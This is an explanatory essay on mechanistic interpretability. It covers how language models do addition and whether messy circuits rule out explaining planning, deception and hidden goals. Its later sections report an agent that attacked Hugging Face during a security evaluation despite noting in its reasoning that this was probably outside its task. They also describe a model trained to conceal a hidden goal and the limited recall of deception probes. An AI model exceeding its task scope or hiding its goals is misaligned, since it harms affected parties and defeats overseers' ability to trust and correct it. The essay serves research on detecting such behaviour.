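# Do messy arithmetic circuits mean that planning and deception in language models cannot be explained?

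## What would it mean to explain a language model's behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal parts and how they affect one another. In one of the field's better-known results, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. They reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that one group of components narrowed down the rough size of the answer while another fixed its last digit. They did not find the method taught in schools, which adds the digits in columns and carries.

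Some readers conclude that if a language model uses a messy mechanism even to add two small numbers, one of the simplest tasks it is given, nobody will manage to explain planning, deception or hidden goals from a model's internals. The strength of this argument depends on what "explain" means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with about thirty authors, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. By that standard, an explanation may have to work on inputs that nobody has examined, but the mechanism need not be tidy.

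### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that shows non-experts what happens inside a model. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises each list step by step.

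A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text (never from later ones). Its MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, then works on each position separately, using a large number of simple units, the MLP neurons. Both parts add their output to the list of numbers, and neither overwrites it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this as two equations. In simplified form, a layer does the following to the state x at one position:

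x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

So the state at any depth is the sum of the starting values and everything the earlier parts have added, and a researcher can ask how much each of them contributed.

After the last layer, the model converts the state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. This routine doesn't obviously require the model to represent anything beyond the next token, so it is a real question whether models plan at all.

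A model's mechanism usually can't be read off neuron by neuron, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the model's activity that each stand for one recognisable concept. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature that responded most strongly to fragments such as "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk", and they interpreted it as a feature for mostly Polish surnames. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, whether features, neurons or attention heads, that together produce most of its behaviour on one task.

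### Tools for looking inside

The most direct way to find out what a part of a model does is to change it and watch the output. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its internal activity, and pastes that activity into a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If pasting one layer's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run raises the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome", that layer carries information about the landmark. Pasting from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the parts that track language. The method can't detect whatever the two prompts have in common. Pasting from a working run into a broken one shows which parts suffice to restore a behaviour, while pasting the other way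 shows which parts the behaviour needs, and these may not be the same.

In ablation, a blunter method, the researcher switches a component off by fixing its output at zero or at its average over many inputs, then measures how far performance drops. On the Colosseum prompt, a drop could mean that the component handled the landmark, English, or statements about places in general. A small drop is also ambiguous, because other components sometimes take over from the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of the lost performance.

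Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature or direction while the model runs. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on an intermediate step about the state, because if the model had simply memorised the whole sentence, there would be no such step to change.

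A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as honesty, from the model's activity without changing the model. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes using paired instructions to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements, saving the model's activity on the statements, and fitting a classifier that separates the two sets. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses the activity at the last token of finished honest and deceptive replies. Either way, the classifier learns whatever happens to distinguish the two sets of examples. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe detects a correlation, so the information may be present without the model using it.

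Patching, steering and probing all work better if one already has good units to work on. This is where transcoders come in. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP layer: it receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, of which only a few are active at once. Dunefsky and colleagues train it to make the following quantity small:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (total activity of the transcoder's units)

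The first term penalizes bad imitation and the second penalizes using many units. Raising λ makes the description sparser and usually more readable, but makes the copy less accurate. With the copy in place, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same position is the product of how active the earlier feature is on this input and a fixed connection strength, which can be computed from the weights without running the model on any text.

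*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built on this to draw attribution graphs, which show how features caused one another and the output on one prompt. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" feed features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut runs alongside this two-step route. The full graphs are enormous, so the researchers prune them. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes often remain. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits even for a prompt of tens of words.

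The imitation is also far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP neurons in an 18-layer test model with transcoder features, and the top prediction matched the original's on 50% of their test prompts. They add error nodes to each graph so that it still sums to the real output. Each error node stands for the difference between what the real MLP produced and what the transcoder reconstructed, and nobody knows what is in it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these errors often account for a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex or rare prompts. The graphs also record what information the attention heads moved, but not why the heads attended to those positions.

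Error nodes show how much is missing from an attribution graph, but they don't reveal when a transcoder produces the right output through a different computation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary, but the possibility is a good reason to treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis, as Lindsey and colleagues do, and to test it by steering the original model.

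### Naming parts, predicting behaviour, ruling something out

People who ask for an explanation of a model's behaviour may want to identify the parts responsible, predict what the model will do on new inputs, or be assured that something is absent from it. An explanation that achieves one of these goals does not necessarily achieve the others.

Naming the parts is the most modest aim. To show that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for Texas and uses them to reach "Austin", researchers need only find those features on one prompt and confirm by intervention that they matter there. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, and say that they got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A low success rate doesn't weaken an existence proof, but the labels may be wrong. Researchers usually label a component by looking at the texts that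 activate it most, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that this method often yields plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

Prediction requires more, because the account has to hold on inputs that weren't used to produce it. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with their surname example. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that the Polish-surname feature activates some later feature. That experiment doesn't show whether an English surname would have activated the later feature too, or whether the Polish-surname feature could fire on another prompt without activating it. Heimersheim and Nanda say the same of patching in general, that its results don't show how a model behaves outside the kind of prompt tested.

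In another respect, prediction demands less, because it doesn't require knowing the mechanism. A probe might predict a model's false statements quite well without showing how the model produces them. An account in terms of a few high-level variables might predict a model's choices without mentioning any neurons. Causal abstraction is the formal theory of when such an account is legitimate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single level of description is the correct one. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules, and which of these counts as the explanation depends on what they want to use it for.

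Showing that a model lacks something is much harder than either. The claim that a model has no hidden goal covers every input and every component, including whatever the error nodes contain. If a search finds no feature for something, the model may lack it, or the tool may have missed it. Sharkey and colleagues report a case in which the tool missed it. They looked at sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders that reconstruct a model's activity from sparse features. Those trained on ordinary pretraining text generally contained no good feature for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on chat-formatted text did.

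The same difficulty affects detectors, which can score well overall and still miss many cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for falsification by AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). The probe scores 0.979 on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a detector in use needs a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it catches 18.9%. The probe also reads the activity of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replays runs that a Gemini model produced, so these figures may not carry over to a probe inside the agent itself. A detector like this could be very useful for finding examples to investigate, but an auditor could conclude fairly little from its failure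 to flag a given run.

### Planning, deception and hidden goals as behaviour

All three words seem to describe a mind, and Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether frontier models have the cognitive states that lying and deceiving require. We can make a lot of progress without settling that question if we define all three by patterns in what a model does.

A model plans when its earlier output depends on the end point it is heading towards, so that a different end point would change the earlier steps. Researchers who study how this happens inside the model distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the preceding words so that the later word or concept fits.

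Strategic deception is causing someone to hold a false belief in order to reach a goal. This purpose distinguishes it from a mistake, which can also leave someone with a false belief. A rough behavioural test for the purpose is whether the false statement appears when it would help towards the goal and disappears when it would not. If so, ignorance is a poor explanation. A model has a hidden goal when its choices across many situations favour an outcome that it does not disclose, or denies, when people ask what it is aiming at.

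Asking a model how it reached an answer is not enough to explain its behaviour, partly because its account may be wrong. After Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered 95 to the sum from the beginning, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph for that exchange showed the same features as before and no such procedure. They suggest that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a different process. Nothing here suggests deception, but the model gave a fluent, specific and wrong account even though a false answer served no purpose.

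Self-reports are even less informative when a false answer serves a purpose, because a model that deceives strategically can give the same reassuring reply as an honest one. Testing the model's behaviour helps, but the behaviours in question vary with circumstances, and testers can try only some of those circumstances. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers still found features related to it in the model's activity.

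## How do language models add, and in what sense is the mechanism messy?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models add by using a general procedure, such as column addition, that works for any pair of numbers, or by recalling memorised sums. They concluded that models do something in between, using a "bag of heuristics" made up of many partial rules that each cover a simple numerical pattern. On their account, the model favours the right answer because that answer fits more of the rules than its competitors do.

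Their paper makes the most detailed case for calling arithmetic in language models messy, but the experiments support that claim much better in some senses of "messy" than in others.

### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older and weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving them extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". The numbers ranged from 0 to 300. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it processes 226 as one token and produces the whole answer in one step.

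To find the circuit, the researchers patched one component at a time, using 100 prompts for each of the four basic operators. Take "226 − 68 =", whose answer r is 158. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer r′ is 38. Then they measured

E = ½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. E is large when the patch makes 38 much more likely or 158 much less likely, which means that the component matters for the calculation.

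The circuit they found has a fairly simple layout. The first MLP layer adds information about each number separately. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy the operands and the operator to the last position, the equals sign, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model work out the answer there. Probes support this picture. The researchers trained one at every layer and position to read off the correct answer, and only those at the last position did well, from layer 16 onwards.

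They then tested whether the circuit is enough by fixing everything outside it at its average activity. Their measure of faithfulness is

F(c) = [NL(c) − NL(∅)] / [NL(M) − NL(∅)]

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the correct answer has the highest logit. M is the whole model, c is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every component fixed at its average. Subtracting NL(∅) removes the score that the correct answer would get even without the circuit. If NL(M) were 1, NL(c) were 0.98 and NL(∅) were 0.50, F would be 0.48 / 0.50, or 0.96.

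The mean F over the four operators in Llama3-8B was 0.96. Multiplication scored lowest, at 0.90, and needed 20 attention heads where the other operators needed six. The mean is high, but F measures how close the correct answer comes to the top score, and Nikankin and colleagues treat it as a proxy for accuracy. They also computed it only on prompts that the model already answered correctly. The result therefore shows that the circuit can produce the model's right answers, but not where its wrong answers come from.

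### Neurons as partial rules

A circuit made of whole MLP layers doesn't explain much, since each layer contains thousands of neurons. The researchers therefore patched neurons one by one and found that about 200 per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the neurons that matter for one operator matter only for that operator.

What each neuron contributes follows from how an MLP layer works. Leaving out constants, its output is a sum over neurons:

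MLP output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

Here h is how strongly a neuron fires on this prompt, and v is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the model's state, scaled by h. Plotting h for every pair of operands shows when the neuron fires, and converting v into token scores shows which answers it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another neuron, in layer 31, matters for addition and raises the scores of the ten numbers from 250 to 259 the most. Other neurons respond to a single operand, for example when it leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5. Such a neuron can't determine the answer by itself, and often provides information that later layers use.

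Nikankin and colleagues sorted these heuristic neurons into five families. A neuron may respond to a range of values, a remainder, a pattern of digits, equal operands or, in division only, a small set of unrelated results. To test a neuron against a rule, they listed the prompts to which the rule applies and took an equal number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. For rules about results, they weighted the activity by how much the neuron promoted the correct answer. A neuron matched a rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule.

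That percentage depends on how many rules a neuron could match. The remainder family alone has 83 variants for each operand and 83 for the result, and one neuron can match several rules, so some labels may fit only loosely. The researchers also chose the 60% threshold by inspecting matches by hand, because there are no known correct labels to check against. They acknowledge that their categories are easy for people to recognise but may not be the ones the model uses.

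### How "226 − 68 =" comes out as 158

A neuron can detect that a result lies between 150 and 180 before the model has worked out the result, because this requires only the rough sizes of the operands. For example, about 230 minus about 70 is about 160. Similarly, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the operands.

The table below is a toy version of the vote. The 150–180 rule comes from Nikankin and colleagues. The other two rules and the weight of one point per rule are illustrative, though the paper does describe rules of this kind.

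| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 (reported) | Ends in 8 (illustrative) | Tens digit is 5 (illustrative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

158 is the only number that satisfies all three rules, though no single rule picks it out. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, by different amounts, and others don't fire. For instance, Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron that fires when the result is divisible by 8, so it doesn't fire for 158. They call the collection a bag because the contributions add up, with no fixed sequence of steps like the one in column addition.

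### Removing the rules

The labels would mean little if removing the labelled neurons had no specific effect, and Nikankin and colleagues checked this in two ways.

In one experiment, the researchers switched off every neuron that matched a given rule, one rule at a time. They tested the model on 100 prompts to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't, all of which the intact model got right. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the prompts where the rule applied, and by less on the others. The researchers say accuracy didn't collapse because many neurons fail to fire on some of the prompts their rule covers, and because other rules still support the right answer when one is missing.

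In the other experiment, the researchers worked out for each sum which rules applied to its operands and correct answer, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This hurt accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is good evidence that the labels capture something real about the neurons, because the researchers could tell from the numbers in a sum which neurons the model needed for it.

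To test whether the model learns a tidy algorithm early in training and loses it later, the researchers repeated the experiment on versions of Pythia saved throughout training. The earliest version that performed well at arithmetic, saved after 23,000 of 143,000 steps, already relied on heuristic neurons. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced another mechanism.

The evidence is better for the Llama models than for Pythia and GPT-J. Llama3-8B answered 97% of the addition prompts correctly, while Pythia answered 30% correctly and GPT-J 23%. For Pythia and GPT-J, the circuit therefore describes how the model gets a minority of its sums right.

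### Which sums does the model get wrong?

If a model adds by combining imperfect rules, a researcher who knows all the rules should be able to predict where it will fail. Nikankin and colleagues tried to explain Llama3-8B's failures this way, using 50 prompts it had answered correctly and 50 it had answered wrongly.

They found that the wrongly answered prompts had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than the correctly answered ones, so the errors did not seem to come from having too few rules. They then tested whether the neurons were present but contributed too little. For each prompt, they added up the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer. The total was only slightly higher for the correctly answered prompts.

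Researchers have found the neurons, labelled 91% of them and shown by intervention that they matter, but they still can't predict with any confidence which sums the model will get wrong. The total counts only the support for the correct answer, whereas the model errs when a wrong answer scores higher, so the gap between the two scores might be a better predictor. For now, the bag of heuristics explains the model's successes much better than its failures.

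### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different method, the attribution graph. They plotted the activity of each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They used these plots to label the features in the graph for 36 + 59 and trace, step by step, how the model computes a rough estimate of the sum and its exact last digit.

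The estimate starts with features for adding something near 57. These feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates features for a sum near 92. For the last digit, a feature for an operand ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

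The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, which people use too. In column addition, 6 + 9 gives 15, and the 1 moves to the next column. The model doesn't carry the 1, although its own explanation included that step. It doesn't need to, because its estimate of the rough size already rules out 85.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 + 9" feature active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. It was also active in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and a model can get that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature in the *Polymer* citation, the predicted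 year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last digit came from 9 + 9 = 18.

The same kind of feature can serve as a step in a longer calculation. Claude completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) \* 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also feed a computation that uses 9 as an intermediate result. This reuse counts against the idea that the model has stored a separate trick for every situation. However, Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition.

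There is evidence that the tidy features exist in the model itself and do not just come from the transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues built to be readable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same types of feature in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without using a transcoder. One neuron in layer 21 tracks the last digit of the sum, and another in the same layer tracks whether the sum is odd or even.

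### Addition as turning dials

So far the evidence suggests a collection of rules without much structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that the structure is there if one looks at how the model represents numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that each model represents a number a roughly as a combination of nine quantities:

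a, and, for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a dial with T marks. On the dial with 10 marks, 36 sits at 6 and 59 sits at 9. Adding them means turning the hand nine marks from 6, which brings it to 5. On the dial with 100 marks, turning the hand 59 marks from 36 brings it to 95. The representation also contains a straight line for a itself, so the whole shape is a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call adding by rotation the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small networks.

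They tested the helix by patching. In GPT-J, pasting in the model's real activity for the correct operand raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 8.34. Pasting in only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a generic statistical summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, so the helix's nine-term formula doesn't succeed merely because it is flexible.

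Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and the MLPs from layer 19 on turn it into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. They wrote a formula for the input to each of these neurons in terms of the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with values from the formulas, the neurons kept roughly three quarters of their performance.

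Dials with few marks make small errors in a sum easier to avoid than a straight line does, because neighbouring numbers sit far apart on them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997), but adding along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. A small imprecision on the line is enough to turn 95 into 94 or 96.

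This account may not contradict the bag of heuristics. A neuron that follows the dial with 10 marks fires for every sum with a certain last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it as a digit-pattern rule. Many of the rules in the bag may be descriptions of how single neurons respond to the dials. But Nikankin and colleagues maintain that periodic features are only part of a wider mechanism, and some of their rules, such as the one for equal operands, have no obvious counterpart on a dial.

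Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate how the MLPs carry out the central step of the Clock account, which is combining two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they didn't find this computation in the model. The helix for a + b explained less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models, and they think this model probably uses modified algorithms.

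They got further than Nikankin and colleagues in explaining errors, at least for GPT-J. When told to output only a number and given smaller operands, this model got 80.5% of sums right. Its wrong answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The likely cause is that the final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so that 85 and 105 also score highly when the answer is 95. The scores also tend to favour smaller numbers, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common and why the model struggles more with large operands. A failure to carry is a less likely cause, because it should make answers that are 10 too low more common where the last digits of the operands add up to 10 or more, and a statistical test found no such tendency. The account explains what a typical wrong answer looks like, but it doesn't predict which sums the model will get wrong.

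### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence so far of a shared, organised procedure. They found it in Llama-3.1-8B, where the Clock account had looked weakest. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, so the obvious hypothesis was that the model moves six steps around a circle of twelve.

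To work out which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching between the two tasks. When they copied the model's internal representation of the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they instead copied the representation from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. The method produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers can't fully explain the extra 100, but suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it deals with months.

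Most of the computation happens in a single MLP layer, layer 18, and mostly in 28 of its neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each period can be pictured as a dial with that many positions, and the contributions of the neurons in a group add up to an arrow pointing to the correct position. Two of the neurons distinguish odd from even, and without them the model's probabilities spread from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

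These neurons may also help fill the gap in the Clock account. In Llama models, each MLP neuron multiplies two signals. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from the starting point and the other from the number of steps. The trigonometric identity requires this kind of product, of one quantity that depends on a and another that depends on b. But on ordinary addition, both signals depend on both operands in all 28 neurons. Feucht and colleagues present the role of multiplication as a hypothesis.

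Their patching also showed where some errors occurred. Llama-3.1-8B often gets questions like "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When the researchers pasted activations from these failed runs into an addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum (30 for this question) in 63% of interventions. In these cases the model had added correctly but converted the sum into the wrong month. This explains the errors better than a count of matching rules does, because it identifies the step that failed. However, the researchers didn't work out how the conversion step operates, and they studied only one model.

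### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Arithmetic usually appears in forms other than short symbolic prompts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether the heuristic neurons also matter for word problems and Python code, using three Llama-3 models with one to eight billion parameters. The format makes a large difference to accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of the multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems.

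The important neurons overlapped substantially between the formats, especially among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. The researchers kept only the neurons that all three formats shared and fixed the other late-layer MLP neurons at their average values. Keeping enough shared neurons preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction, while fixing the shared neurons quickly destroyed it.

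Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and between 80% and 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of an equal number of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the model fails because the same circuit is in a different state, not because it uses a different circuit.

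The experiment supports the claim that the same neurons can output the answer in every format. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in the failed runs. The successful run had already reached the right answer, and these neurons output the answer, so copying their activity could correct the output wherever the original error occurred. For example, the model might have processed the word problem incorrectly many layers earlier.

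The study also suggests that the labels depend partly on the prompt format. Naganna and colleagues classified each shared neuron separately in the three formats, using the same families of rules as Nikankin and colleagues. Only 30.6% of the neurons received exactly the same set of families in all three, and even for addition the figure was 53.9%. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between any two formats on a scale from 0 to 1. So a label such as "fires when the result ends in 5" describes a neuron's behaviour reasonably well on one kind of prompt, but less accurately on others.

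### Three senses of "messy"

People who call this mechanism messy may mean that the model has no compact algorithm for addition. That seems right at the level of neurons, since thousands of them contribute small, overlapping amounts. It is much less clear one level up, where "place both numbers on several dials, turn, and read off the answer" is a compact description. That description held up in a fair number of causal tests, though it covers only small numbers and leaves some steps unexplained. The transformer design doesn't force addition to be messy, either. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add numbers of several digits and verified its whole algorithm, including rare edge cases, with no known failures. The models in the other studies learned arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict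 text.

How these models tokenize numbers may also matter. Column addition requires separate digits, but a model that receives 226 as one token isn't given the digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models whose numbers are split into single digits might work differently.

The evidence clearly shows that the mechanism has parts a person can understand, so it isn't messy in the sense of being unreadable. Researchers using different tools on different models have repeatedly found neurons and features for last digits, rough sizes and remainders, and intervening on them has the effects you would expect from their labels. However, the labels are approximate, people chose the categories, and about 9% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B fit none of them.

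In the third sense, a mechanism is messy if knowing it doesn't allow reliable prediction. Whether addition is messy in this sense depends on what one wants to predict. Researchers can predict quite well what an intervention will do, as the change from 1995 to 1998 shows. They can sometimes say what form an error will take or which step failed. But nobody in these studies has used the mechanism to identify in advance which sums a model will get wrong. Of the three senses, this is the one that should worry people who reason from addition to deception, because a safety auditor also wants to know about the rare cases in which a model departs from its usual behaviour.

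Even the successful predictions come mostly from short prompts that make it obvious what to calculate. In ordinary text, a model must first work out that it needs to add, and which numbers. The studies of journal dates and word problems show that the model then adds using familiar parts, but they leave the earlier step largely unexplained.

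## How does the argument run from addition to deception, and where can it fail?

The inference from messy addition to hopelessness about deception, or the argument from addition for short, is easier to assess with its steps written out:

1. Addition is among the simplest tasks that a language model performs.
2. The mechanism by which a model adds is messy.
3. Harder behaviours, such as planning and deception, have mechanisms that are at least as messy.
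4. Making a model safe requires explaining the mechanisms behind these behaviours.
5. So the project of making models safe by explaining them is hopeless.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people can't usefully explain a mechanism as messy as the one for addition. This assumption is easy to overlook because "messy" can change meaning during the argument. If "messy" means only that thousands of neurons make small, overlapping contributions, a messy mechanism can still have a useful explanation, as the arithmetic studies show.

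The argument is stronger if "messy" means that knowing the mechanism doesn't let researchers reliably predict what a model will do. If they can't predict which sums a model will get wrong, even though they know every right answer, it is reasonable to doubt that they could predict when a model will deceive someone.

### Who holds the premises?

Nobody seems to have published the argument in full. Nikankin and colleagues, whose work supplies the evidence for a messy mechanism, chose arithmetic as a representative reasoning task and say their finding could apply to other reasoning tasks, which is a cautious version of premise 3. But they draw no conclusion about deception. They suggest that making models better at mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, because adjustments to a finished model, such as steering, may not be enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark would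 dispute premise 2, since they describe addition as a fairly compact procedure.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the closest thing to a published version of the argument. Its author trained a transformer with about 600,000 parameters to add three-digit numbers. Probes read the digits of the answer perfectly from the model's activity, and the carries almost perfectly. The author then used activation patching to find which components the model relied on, and tested the resulting hypotheses on new data without changing them. Some held up, but others that had fitted the original examples well failed on the new ones.

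The post connects this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack might be outside the scope of its task, but continued. The author argues that if a plausible story about carrying a 1 can be wrong, we should be at least as suspicious of a plausible story about intent, such as that the agent knew it shouldn't attack and did so anyway. This is a good argument for testing such explanations on new cases, but it doesn't imply that they will all fail. The author also says that the experiment can't tell us whether the agent had an internal representation of the boundary it crossed.

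The most forceful critics of mechanistic explanation, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), reject premise 4. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that safety research can make progress without mechanistic understanding. They favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks has helped to develop.

### The case from complexity

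Hendrycks and Hiscott make the best general case for expecting bottom-up explanation to fail, and it doesn't depend on addition. Their AI Frontiers essay describes AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists who study such systems usually work at a higher level. For example, meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere.

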